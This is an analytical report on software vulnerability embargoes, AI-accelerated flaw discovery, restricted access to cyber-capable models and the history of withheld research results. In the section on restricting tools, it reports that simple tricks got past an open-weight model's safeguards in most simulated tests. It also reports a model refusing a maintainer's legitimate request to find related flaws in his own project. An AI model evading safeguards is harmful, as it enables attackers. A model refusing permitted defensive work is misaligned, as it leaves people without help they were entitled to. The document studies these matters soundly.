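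The ten minutes are weaker evidence than they sound, because automated scanners constantly probe public servers for common kinds of flaw, and a match in one server's log could be a coincidence. Madhavapeddy's experiment with the agent is more convincing, and so is a case from two months later. On 16 October a researcher told the security company Chainguard that something was coming in PHP, the language behind a large share of the world's websites. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, says in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) that the company found the flaw that night using its own tools and a leading AI model with a basic prompt.

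This case fell somewhere between rediscovery and a leak, because Chainguard knew where to look but the hint contained almost no information. Embargoes have always allowed vague warnings, and vendors often announce that an important update is coming so that customers can prepare. In 2025 Project Zero began a trial of naming the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw. If a product's name is sometimes enough to find the flaw, that kind of notice is more dangerous now than when Google designed it.

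### How the rules changed

The curl project used to tell people who found a vulnerability not to enter it in the public bug tracker or disclose anything about it before the formal announcement (curl's *Reporting vulnerabilities* still describes this process). Since 26 October 2026, under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the project has asked them to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities directly in that tracker, preferably with a proposed fix. High- and critical-severity vulnerabilities stay private.

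Bressers (2026), who writes about open-source security, argues in *Dear Open Source Developers* that other projects should do something similar, mostly because of the extra work of keeping flaws secret. A maintainer handling an embargoed flaw can't use the project's public code repository, automatic tests or usual reviewers, and has to remember who knows what about each flaw. Companies with whole teams for this still make mistakes, and volunteers may now have to do it a hundred times a month. Bressers admits that leaving a critical flaw in a public tracker for months might help attackers, and that his predictions are speculation.

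The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, went further. Under their rules, which Rudra (2026) describes in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, finders must treat any bug found with AI help as already public because, the developers say, several researchers tend to find the same bug on the same day. The fix goes out on the open mailing lists, where automatic systems and other developers can test it. The finder sends the code that triggers the bug to the maintainers privately, and the public description of the fix leaves out how to exploit it. For other bugs, the usual limit on secrecy is seven days. AI did not cause that limit, since kernel developers have for years kept embargoes to roughly a week.

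Keeping the trigger code private may not protect users for long. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave an open-weight model security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working attacks for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A public fix therefore gives attackers a fairly detailed hint. The kernel developers answer that attackers probably know about the bug already, which is plausible for flaws that several people find in a day but much less so for the rest.

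Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's embargo from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for all others, for flaws reported from 1 January 2027. After a patch is available, the company will wait 30 days instead of 45 before sharing full technical details. It says it is seeing more rediscovery of flaws as models improve, and that models can also help write fixes. Anthropic will negotiate a schedule for flaws that vendors can't fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure. The new policy doesn't cover findings that no human has reviewed.

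A shorter deadline helps users only if vendors meet it. The same simple model of exposure can show this, with attackers finding half of all such flaws within 90 days. If a vendor normally needs 60 days for a fix, users are exposed for about 12 days on average under a 90-day deadline. If a 30-day deadline makes the vendor finish in 30 days, exposure drops to about 3 days. If the vendor still takes 60 days and the finder publishes on day 30, exposure rises to about 33 days. Roughly seven in ten vendors would have to meet the 30-day deadline for it to do more good than harm. At the older rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, more than 99% would have to.

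Faster rediscovery makes the case for a shorter window much stronger, but seven in ten is still a demanding target for volunteer-run projects. Anthropic promises to include a patch or workaround with its reports where it can, and to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large batch. It has also been flexible about the old deadline. Some serious flaws it reported more than 90 days ago are still unpublished, and it is giving their maintainers another 30 days.

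### The defence of embargoes

Red Hat, which sells a supported version of Linux, thinks the critics have confused finding a flaw with dealing with it. Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that AI's speed does not remove the need for a process run by people who trust each other. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026) sets out the same position in more detail. However quickly a machine finds a flaw, specialists still need time to confirm that it is real, judge how much it matters, write a fix that doesn't break anything and tell operators what to do.

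This is a good argument for coordination but a somewhat weaker one for secrecy, since people can also coordinate in public. Distributors like Red Hat particularly need advance notice because they have to prepare their own versions of each fix. They also have paid staff to handle embargoes, which many upstream volunteers lack.

The PHP flaws show the value of advance notice and how fragile it has become. Close to 100 vendors were preparing a joint release, which the organisers had already brought forward by a day because of leaks. On 21 October Chainguard shipped its fixed versions at 07:41, more than six hours before everyone else. Lorenc said other vendors had confirmed that attacks were happening, which under the usual guidelines justifies an early release. Nils Adermann of the PHP Foundation replied that people had only been probing and that nobody had confirmed a working attack. *PHP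 Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* (Gooding, 2026) covers the Foundation's complaint.

Both accounts may describe the same events. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the patches, and says mass activity began shortly after the patches came out. But attempts can fail, and Jones (2026), in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*, reported confirmed successes only on 27 October. If the Foundation is right, the embargo held until the last morning in the most important sense, though it was still a close call. Barnes, who thought Chainguard was wrong, pointed out that somebody is always probing, so there would be no embargoes if probes were enough to end them.

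The unilateralist's curse is severe in a group this large. If each of 100 vendors independently had a 2% chance of breaking the embargo, the chance that at least one would break it would be 87%.

Space Rogue was angrier about why companies break embargoes. In November his employer, the security company Semgrep, was preparing protections for its customers when another company published details of a serious flaw about six hours early, before the vendor had released its patch. He blamed marketing departments that want to be first with a blog post. He has supported full disclosure for decades and still accepts it when a vendor refuses to act. He also accepts breaking an embargo when attacks are under way. But he argued that a company that dislikes an embargo should refuse to join, and that one that joins and then publishes early should expect no more invitations.

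This is a norm in Bicchieri's sense, because people expect restraint from each other and punish those who don't show it. Lorenc's behaviour fits too, because he apologised for the stress he had caused and claimed an exception that the guidelines allow. People in the field still broadly agree that they should keep an embargo once they have accepted it, but they increasingly disagree about which flaws deserve one.

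How quickly other people rediscover a flaw could settle part of that disagreement. If they find it within a day, as the kernel developers say of AI-found bugs, an embargo is hardly worth the trouble. If they need four months, an embargo of several weeks still protects people. Valsorda and Red Hat may both be right about different flaws, and a maintainer often can't tell from a new report how soon others will find the same flaw.

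### Restricting the tools

While individual flaws were being kept secret for less time, AI companies began to restrict the models that find them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic staff, reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before malicious groups had a comparable model. Anthropic now also lets vetted security professionals apply for versions of Claude with looser safeguards. OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Its first members include Semgrep and Socket, the security company that published Gooding's article.

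This is managed access applied to a tool, and it gives defenders the kind of head start that helped them in Landolt and colleagues' game. But the company decides who counts as a defender. Madhavapeddy was fixing a real flaw in his own project and asked Claude Fable to look for related problems. It refused, and he had no access through Glasswing. He then used DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model that an attacker could also have used, and it found several.

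Whether the restriction works therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months. On its index of cybersecurity skill, summarised by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. A closed model from March scored 157, and two from April scored 162 and 165, the higher score belonging to Mythos Preview. The best closed models had by then reached 171. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests, so a difference of two or three points may not mean much.

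Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models directly and got a similar result. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month figure came from 70 separate tasks, and the seven-month figure came from a smaller set of simulated attacks on whole networks. Those networks had no active defenders, so neither figure shows how a model would do against a well-guarded company. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had broadly held. Mythos 5 dates from June, and Kimi's developer released its model's weights about five months later, in November.

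About half a year is therefore a reasonable estimate of a restricted model's lead over models anyone can download. Five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was similarly good at building complete attacks, and simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to stress these results, but AISI also met little resistance from the open-weight models it tested in July. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't take it back or monitor how they use it.

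Closed models keep improving, and each new one can renew defenders' lead by giving them another few months with abilities that the public doesn't yet have. But in that time defenders have to find the flaws, fix them and get users to install the fixes, and maintainers are already behind. If a defender finds ten thousand flaws in April and can fix only some of them by October, an open-weight model may find the rest.

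Governments could try to extend the lead by restricting open-weight models, though an American rule would not bind Z.ai. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a voluntary White House scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of some closed models, which reportedly excludes open ones. The article also reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used one to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Henry Papadatos, another expert quoted there, thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't change tactics in a week as a criminal gang can.

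### Shorter secrets and narrower access

AI has made software flaws easier to find and exploit. Keeping a particular flaw secret now gives defenders less time, because anyone with a good enough model may find it. Only a few companies can build the best model, so withholding it still gives defenders months. Someone who reports a serious flaw under Anthropic's new policy can normally expect 30 days of secrecy, while the restricted model that found it may stay ahead of public models for about 180 days.

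Limiting access to the strongest models also helps embargoes hold. While few people have these models, fewer people rediscover the flaws they find, and a 30-day embargo has a fair chance of holding. When an open-weight model catches up, the flaws that defenders have not yet fixed become easier for everyone to find at about the same time. Deadlines may then have to get shorter again, unless maintainers have cleared most of the backlog.

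This evidence only partly supports the claim that cheaper exploitation erodes openness. AI companies did restrict their tools, citing danger, but that decision came from employers who also sell access to the tools. Curl and the kernel developers changed their own rules to publish more, partly because bugs had become easier to find and partly because volunteers were exhausted. Curl might well have opened its tracker even if the bugs had been slow and expensive to find, as long as it was still receiving too many reports.

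## How long withheld results stayed secret

The time between someone withholding a result and an outsider publishing it shows roughly how long the secret lasted. If discovery has become easier, that interval should have shortened. Few cases have usable dates. Google's quantum circuits are the best-documented case because the people who hid them, the people who forged the proof and the person who reproduced the circuits all published accounts within about two months.

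### Why Google withheld its circuits

Around mid-2025, Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google Quantum AI, found a way for a quantum computer to add points on an elliptic curve using far fewer resources. This addition is the most resource-intensive step in attacking Bitcoin's signatures. He had published similar improvements before, but Gidney (2026) recalls in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that people questioned whether he should publish this one. He puts the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer existing within years at between 10% and 50%. If one did arrive that soon, some companies would still be using the old ciphers, and a published attack might help attackers more than defenders.

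Babbush and colleagues gave further reasons in the March 2026 paper. Software embargoes usually last a few months, but people often wait longer when a flaw is hard to fix, and replacing the cipher that a whole cryptocurrency relies on is very hard. One old type of Bitcoin address holds more than 1.7 million bitcoins, and if an owner has lost the keys, nobody can move the coins to safety.

The team didn't want to stay silent either, because people who overestimate the resources an attack needs may put off upgrading. But a cryptocurrency's value depends on public confidence, and an unsupported estimate could do damage by scaring people, so the team backed its number with a zero-knowledge proof. Babbush and Neven gave 2029 as Google's target for its own move to quantum-resistant ciphers. The secret would have had to last about three years to cover even that move.

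### The forged proof

The proof was only as reliable as the program that checked the secret circuit, and within three weeks Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits had found bugs in that program. The company's *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* describes the two that mattered most. One let a malformed instruction run without adding to the Toffoli gate count, which made the attack look faster than it was. The other let a circuit clear a qubit by using it as both input and output, which breaks the rules of quantum computing.

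Ryan used these to build a fake circuit that appeared to need no Toffoli gates and only 1,164 qubits, 11 fewer than Google's smallest. Google's original code accepted it, and nobody could have told the forged proof from a genuine one by examining it.

Google fixed the code, and its scientific result still held. Before the fix, anyone who found the same bugs could have "proved" an imaginary breakthrough and frightened cryptocurrency investors, which the team had wanted to avoid. Because Google had not published the circuit, specialists had to trust a program instead of checking the circuit themselves. Ryan points out that he could find the bugs only because Google had released that program with clear instructions.

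### Two months, or a year

The forgery revealed nothing about the real circuits. At the start of June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published a complete design for comparable circuits, with working code, in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). His circuits need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates.

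Google's team had published the main idea months before the announcement, in *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits* (2025), a paper about a different quantum algorithm that relies on the same resource-intensive arithmetic. The method splits a long calculation into two parts. The first keeps a compact record of each choice and the second replays that record, so the computer has to hold less in memory at once. Gidney says the team knew that anyone who read its earlier papers could "put two and two together", and didn't expect the result to stay secret until the end of the year.

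Google had asked other teams to adopt its new practice of withholding details, but Schrottenloher, the first outsider to match its result, published in full. He did so because earlier papers had and because he wanted others to be able to reproduce the work. He considered Google's arguments for secrecy outside the paper's scope.

Accounts differ on how long the secret lasted. Bischoff wrote in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that it lasted "only a few days". Trail of Bits noted that another group did post a memory-saving method for the most resource-intensive part of the calculation within days of Google's announcement. But Gidney credits Schrottenloher as the first to match the circuits, after two months.

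Even that figure depends on the starting date. Schrottenloher's paper appeared about two months after Google's announcement, nearly eight months after the paper that revealed the idea, and about a year after Gidney's discovery. Nobody else published matching circuits in the nine or ten months before the announcement. That fits Gidney's view that announcing a secret attracts rivals, although the crucial technique was public for only about the last five of those months.

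### What the AI agents added

On 30 May the company Eigen Labs opened a public challenge to build a better circuit than Google's for the same step. Gidney called the challenge a direct consequence of Google's paper. More than 100 people took part, most of them using AI agents, and each could build on everyone else's best entry. The organisers scored each entry by multiplying its number of qubits by its number of Toffoli gates, and they tested entries with a method Google had devised for its proof.

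*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 July the best entry's score was less than half of Google's. This comparison overstates the entry's advantage, because the challenge let one of the two points be ordinary data, while Google's version of the attack needs both in quantum form. A variant that meets this requirement used 1,162 qubits and about 1.7 million Toffoli gates, compared with 1,175 and 2.7 million for Google's smallest circuit. Nobody had yet tested the variant inside a complete attack.

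This is good evidence that AI agents can easily improve a published design, but much weaker evidence that they would have uncovered the secret themselves. Google's record-and-replay technique had been public for months, yet no entry used it until Schrottenloher had shown how to apply it to elliptic curves. Long and colleagues add that the challenge was only days old at that point and had few participants, so the agents had had little opportunity.

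In October, Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026) went further in *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*. They had models propose circuits while a separate program checked and scored them. On seven of eight tasks, the search reduced the numbers of qubits and Toffoli gates below the best published figures. On the eighth, it found a new design for modular inversion, a form of division that had long been the most resource-intensive part of adding points on a curve. With this design, a method that specialists had thought unsuitable for quantum computers became practical. Several good designs were public by then, so the models may have had more to learn from than Schrottenloher did, but the inversion design was a new architecture and more than a trimmed version of someone else's.

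### Gidney's change of mind

Gidney concluded on 1 June that "we should just publish openly." His first complaint was that keeping one result secret means keeping others secret too. Quantum circuits share basic parts, so an improvement to one usually improves many, and Google would have had to hold back the earlier paper as well to protect its result.

Gidney also blamed the announcement. Quantum computing is a tiny field, and he thought that wide attention could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. Those people would also know that an answer exists, and knowing that may be half the work. His example is George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics as a student because he thought they were homework. Finally, criminals and hostile governments can learn from a proof whom to threaten. This hardly matters while no machine can run the attack, but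 it would matter a great deal if one could.

This counts more against announcing a secret than against keeping one. Aaronson, in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, was reminded of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who calculated in Britain in 1940 that a bomb would need surprisingly little uranium-235. They told the government instead of publishing the result in a journal. Their number was itself the secret, because it showed that a bomb was feasible, whereas Google published its number and withheld the method. If Gidney is right about Dantzig, Google gave away a good part of the secret on the day it published the number.

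If Google had said nothing, users would not have learned that they had less time to upgrade. Silence can also reveal that secret work is under way. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

The two months of secrecy probably prevented no attacks. Bischoff puts the July 2026 record at just under 100 logical qubits, less than a tenth of what the attack needs. Secrecy would have helped only if it had lasted until much larger machines existed, and it ended years too early. The team seems to have taken the failure well. Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher and later commented on drafts of the paper about the challenge. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both that paper and Google's.

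### Four older secrets

Researchers at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out public-key encryption in secret before Diffie and Hellman published it in 1976. James Ellis showed in 1970 that it could work in principle. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks devised essentially the method later known as RSA, and in 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found the key exchange that Diffie and Hellman later published. GCHQ kept all of this secret as a matter of course and confirmed the work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

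The secrecy seems to have achieved little, and its main effect was to deny Britain the credit. GCHQ saw no practical use for the method on the computers of the time, and it was public by 1977 anyway.

IBM kept a more valuable result secret for longer. By 1974 its engineers had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack a cipher by encrypting pairs of messages with chosen differences and tracking how those differences affect the output. They strengthened the Data Encryption Standard against it. The NSA already knew the technique and wanted it kept secret because it worked on many other ciphers and gave American codebreakers an advantage. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990. By then, designers elsewhere had produced ciphers that it could easily break, including FEAL, a Japanese cipher from 1987. Users of the American standard were safer than they knew, but many suspected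 a back door because IBM wouldn't explain the design.

In October 2013 researchers at the California Department of Public Health reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, from a baby with botulism. They withheld its genetic sequence because they knew of no antitoxin that worked against it. Federal scientists published the strain's genome in December 2014, and tests reported in 2015 showed that an existing antitoxin did neutralise the toxin. The federal scientists had samples of the same bacterium and hadn't discovered the toxin independently, so the publication date shows when the authorities were ready to release the sequence but is little evidence of how hard it was to find.

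OpenAI described GPT-2 in a paper in February 2019 but withheld the largest trained version for fear that it would be used for fake news and spam. In June a student in Munich, Connor Leahy, announced that he had built a copy, but later decided not to release it. In August two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy. They built it with roughly $50,000 worth of computing and code adapted from Grover, a fake-news model whose developers had made its code public. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that OpenAI's delay was too long, since software embargoes often last only about a month.

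OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The nine-month delay gave researchers time to study how to detect machine-written text. It is unclear whether the delay prevented any harm, because a determined spammer could have downloaded the students' version by August.

| Withheld result | Holder | Reason | Time until others published it |
|---|---|---|---|
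| Idea of public-key encryption, 1970 | GCHQ | Official secrecy | Nearly 7 years |
| Method equivalent to RSA, 1973 | GCHQ | Official secrecy | Under 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis, by 1974 | IBM and the NSA | American advantage in codebreaking | About 16 years |
| Botulinum toxin sequence, 2013 | California health department | No known antitoxin | About 14 months |
| Largest GPT-2 model, 2019 | OpenAI | Fake news, spam and other misuse | About 6 months |
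| Quantum circuits, 2025 | Google | Attacks before users could upgrade | 2 months from announcement, about a year from discovery |

### Whether secrets now last less long

A recent secret can appear in the table only if it has already failed, so the recent entries all lasted a short time. This could produce much of the trend toward faster failure in the last column, even if nothing had changed.

Suppose that secrets have always lasted ten years on average, with the same chance of coming out in any year. Of those that began 50 years ago, more than 99% would be public by now, having lasted 9.7 years on average. Of those that began two years ago, only 18% would be public, having lasted just under a year on average. A historian who looked only at published cases would wrongly conclude that secrets now last about a tenth as long as they used to.

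Even the old cases are a biased sample, since GCHQ and IBM eventually disclosed what they had found. If an agency made a discovery in 1974 that nobody has since disclosed or rediscovered, it isn't in the table, though it may have stayed secret longer than any case listed.

GCHQ and IBM said nothing, whereas the California researchers, OpenAI and Google all announced what they were withholding. The secrets that lasted longest were also the unannounced ones, so the table can't separate the effect of the decade from the effect of the announcement.

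The outsiders also weren't all doing the same thing. The Brown students followed a published recipe, and the federal scientists sequenced a sample. Only the cryptographic cases involve somebody working out a hidden method, and Schrottenloher had a large hint. GCHQ's lead also ended about when academics took up cryptography seriously, so the number of people looking probably mattered more than their tools. Even with more people looking, academic cryptographers worked through the whole of the 1980s before any of them published differential cryptanalysis.

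The cases are more useful for showing how secrets get out than for estimating how long they last. Related work revealed part of the withheld result twice, in Google's earlier paper and in Grover's code. Secrets also commonly get out because another group makes the same discovery at nearly the same time, as happened with the two H5N1 groups in 2011 and the two companies that found the undisclosed cryptographic weaknesses of 2026. To predict how long a secret will last, its holder should probably look first at what has already appeared in related papers and how many other groups are close to the same result.

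None of the six is an example of AI uncovering a withheld result. Software offers better evidence that it can, since Chainguard found the PHP flaw in one night from a vague hint. But a flaw in a program is usually much easier to find than a new method of attack, so the same speed-up may not apply to harder results, or may not yet.

Better data would have to include results that stay secret. Researchers could deposit a dated digital fingerprint of each withheld result, like the one in Google's proof, with a trusted archive and open the records after ten years. They would not announce what each result was in the meantime, so the deposits would not attract rivals. Counting how many of the results others had matched, and how soon, would give an estimate of how long secrets last.

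## Statistical studies and surveys of disclosure and restriction

People find thousands of software flaws and usually record the dates, so software has far better statistics on secrecy than any other field. Researchers have used those records to study how publication affects vendors and attackers, and how often two people find the same flaw. Most of this work predates AI models that can find flaws themselves, so its figures are a useful baseline but a poor guide to how long an embargo should last today.

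There is less evidence on restriction than on disclosure. A few studies measure what happened to research after governments limited it, and in some surveys researchers report what they share and why.

### Whether publication speeds up patches

Supporters of full disclosure said that vendors would ignore a flaw until somebody embarrassed them. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) tested this with records from CERT and SecurityFocus, which hosted the Bugtraq list. It found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also fixed severe flaws faster, and fixed flaws that CERT was not handling more slowly.

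The main weakness is that nobody chose at random which flaws to publish. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software data, plotted how long flaws in the group's data had gone without a patch, and the raw curves seemed to contradict the popular belief that publicity makes vendors patch faster. This can happen even if the belief is true. Suppose finders report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fix those first. Published flaws will then wait longer on average, even though publication sped up the patch for each one. Arora and colleagues estimated the effect of severity separately, but vendors know things about a flaw that a database may not record, such as how hard it is to fix.

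Even if immediate publication does speed up a fix by 29 days, that is too little to justify it. If the fix would otherwise have taken 90 days, users would still be exposed for 61 days, compared with about 25 days under an embargo with fast rediscovery.

The data are also from the early 2000s, when many vendors had no routine for handling reports. Many vendors now expect a deadline like Project Zero's, so the threat of publication may prompt much of the patching that publication itself once prompted.

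### Whether publication brings more attacks

For *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) recorded traffic to 14 honeypots during nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. Honeypots are decoy computers that nobody uses for real work, so nearly all the traffic that reaches them is suspicious. The researchers checked this traffic for known signs of attacks on 328 randomly selected flaws. In any given period, some flaws were still secret, some were public but unpatched, and the rest had patches.

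In their simplest comparison, publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks a day on each decoy, and patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by 0.48 a day. These averages appear to contain a sign error. Between the third and fourth periods, attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day, but the paper records a rise of 1.96. With the sign corrected, publishing adds only about 0.25 attacks a day, well within the margin of error, and patching a known flaw makes almost no difference.

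Their other methods are inconclusive. In a regression that follows each flaw over time, publication adds about 0.11 attacks a day and a patch adds another 0.17. In a third model, which allows for the time since publication and patching, a patch for a known flaw removes about 31 attacks a day. That is hard to believe, because the honeypots recorded less than one attack per flaw per day on average. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, so a few heavily attacked flaws can greatly change every estimate. Honeypots also miss attackers who target a particular organisation.

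Two simpler observations from the same study are more useful. Attackers were already exploiting some flaws before publication. When there was no patch, the first attack came an average of 40 days after publication, compared with 16 days when a patch was released with the announcement. The patch probably helped attackers find the flaw, as patches still do.

*The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013) analysed security alerts from 960 clients of an American security company. Attacks spread sooner after immediate disclosure and reached slightly more of the clients' systems, but there were slightly fewer attacks in total. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2015) compared full disclosure with more limited forms. Full disclosure again brought earlier attacks on more targets, and it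 raised the risk of a first attack, but the total volume of attacks stayed the same.

Damage can rise even if the total number of attacks stays the same, because an attack in the first week hits users who have not patched, while the same attack two months later may mostly fail. As in the patching study, though, the finders decided which flaws to publish in full, and they may have chosen ones that would have attracted attackers anyway.

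The effect of full disclosure was larger when people were reporting many flaws at once. Ransbotham and Mitra suggest that attackers may deliberately strike when security staff are busy. If attackers still do this, full disclosure has become more dangerous, because AI now finds flaws in large batches.

Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a 15-month study. Attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders patched them in about nine of those months, and defenders were ahead in the other six. The researchers concluded that the timing of published exploit code can give either side the advantage. They also noted that some companies can't or won't install a patch before attackers arrive, no matter when it is released.

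### How often two people find the same flaw

The best-known estimate of rediscovery comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by RAND, an American research institute. RAND got access to more than 200 exploits that a private group had built between 2002 and 2016 for flaws unknown to the vendors, and checked which of the flaws other people had since found and disclosed. It called the group BUSBY and treated it as a stand-in for a government's own hackers.

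The study considered an owner who once a year throws out everything in the stockpile that has become public. In the median year, the owner would throw out 5.76% of the stockpile. For a purge every 90 days, the median was 0.87%. If the owner threw nothing out for 14 years, 40% of the stockpile would be public by the end.

The yearly figure varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points, larger than the median itself. Ablon and Bogart also estimated from 127 of the exploits that the average one lasts 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. If the chance of discovery is constant, this implies that 13.5% of exploits die each year, more than twice the median yearly rate. The two calculations use different sets of exploits, and a median doesn't reflect how bad the worst years were. At 13.5% a year, a 90-day embargo leaves users exposed for about 38 hours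 on average before the fix, compared with 16 hours at the median rate.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a higher rediscovery rate in the records of four software projects. It counted a serious flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it, even if one was the vendor's own staff or automatic testing system.

| Software | Years | Flaws examined | Share rediscovered |
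|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 21.9% |
| Firefox browser | 2012–2016 | 472 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL encryption library | 2014–2016 | 57 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 12.7% |

The OpenSSL figure is almost certainly too low. The project's records list only one finder for Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that two groups found within days of each other.

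The estimates differ mainly because the studies compare different people. Ablon and Bogart measured how often outsiders found flaws that one skilled private team already had. Herr and colleagues measured how often two members of the same public crowd reported the same flaw. People in that crowd chase the same bounties and often use the same tools, so one would expect them to find the same flaws more often. Ablon and Bogart add that automatic testing tends to find different flaws than reading code does. Their estimate is therefore more relevant to a government with a secret stockpile, while Herr and colleagues' estimate is more relevant to a vendor that has received a bounty report.

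The period of observation also differs. Herr and colleagues could usually see a second report only if it arrived before the vendor released a patch, because reporting a flaw after that brings little benefit. Criminals who found the same flaw would not have reported it. Both gaps make the recorded rate of rediscovery lower than the true rate.

Mistakes in the records, by contrast, inflate estimates of rediscovery. In the first version of the paper, from July 2017, Herr and colleagues reported that 12.57% of Chrome flaws were found again within 60 days. They later discovered that Google's testing system had filed many of the duplicates automatically, and that some people had reported the same flaw twice. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a set of conference slides by Herr, Ablon and colleagues from that year, put Chrome's rate at 6.2%, and the October revision of the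 paper gave 10.8%. The revision also dropped a thought experiment about intelligence agencies' flaws, which had suggested that rediscovery of the US government's secret flaws might account for up to a third of the previously unknown flaws detected in attacks each year.

Less severe flaws seem to be easier to find. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, told Herr and colleagues that people rediscovered 16.9% of its most severe flaws but 28.1% of those one severity level lower. As far as secrecy is concerned, this supports curl's decision to handle lower-severity reports in public and keep serious ones private.

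Rediscovery also tends to come early. About two-thirds of the second reports for both Chrome and Android arrived within a month of the first, and only ten of Chrome's 195 came more than six months later. Patches explain part of this, since they end the period in which a flaw can be reported, but some flaws are probably much easier to find than others. A flaw that nobody else has found after a month is more likely to be a hard one, so an embargo may keep protecting it for a long time. Assuming a constant rate of rediscovery simplifies the arithmetic but ignores this difference between flaws.

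*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) uses the chance of rediscovery to measure how difficult it is to find flaws in Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. It concludes that finding and patching flaws makes attackers' work harder, presumably because the easy ones are found first. AI could therefore raise the chance of rediscovery, because more people with good tools will find the same flaws, but it could also lower it, because the flaws that remain once defenders have fixed the easy ones may be harder for everybody to find.

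The evidence from the AI era comes mostly from reports by people who handle flaws, such as the Linux kernel developers and Anthropic. Neither gives a rate that can be compared with the 2017 figures. For attackers to find half of a stockpile like BUSBY's within 90 days, they would have to discover its flaws about 48 times as fast as RAND's headline rate implies, or 19 times as fast as the average life of 6.9 years implies. That is conceivable now that AI finds so many flaws, but it should not be assumed for every kind of flaw just because it is true of some.

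### The time from disclosure to attack

Before AI, skilled people took some time to build exploits. BUSBY's median time from finding a flaw to having a fully working exploit was 22 days, and 71% of exploits took a month or less. A few took much longer, up to 955 days, although work on them may not have been continuous.

In 2024, according to Madhavapeddy, researchers tested an agent built on GPT-4 on 15 known software flaws. The agent exploited 13 of them (87%) when it had the published descriptions and one (7%) when it didn't. At that point AI had made it much easier to use a known flaw than to discover a new one. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models have become good at discovery as well.

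Madhavapeddy also cites Google's M-Trends report for 2026, which puts the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, meaning that attacks now begin a week before the patch on average. The mean was about 63 days in 2018 and 2019 and fell below zero in 2024. This drop does not show that attackers have become that much faster at turning patches into attacks, because the mean also falls if attackers use more secret flaws or investigators get better at spotting them. A few attacks long before a patch can make the mean negative even if most attacks come after one. For example, if attackers exploit four flaws ten days after their patches and a fifth 75 days before its patch, the mean is minus seven days.

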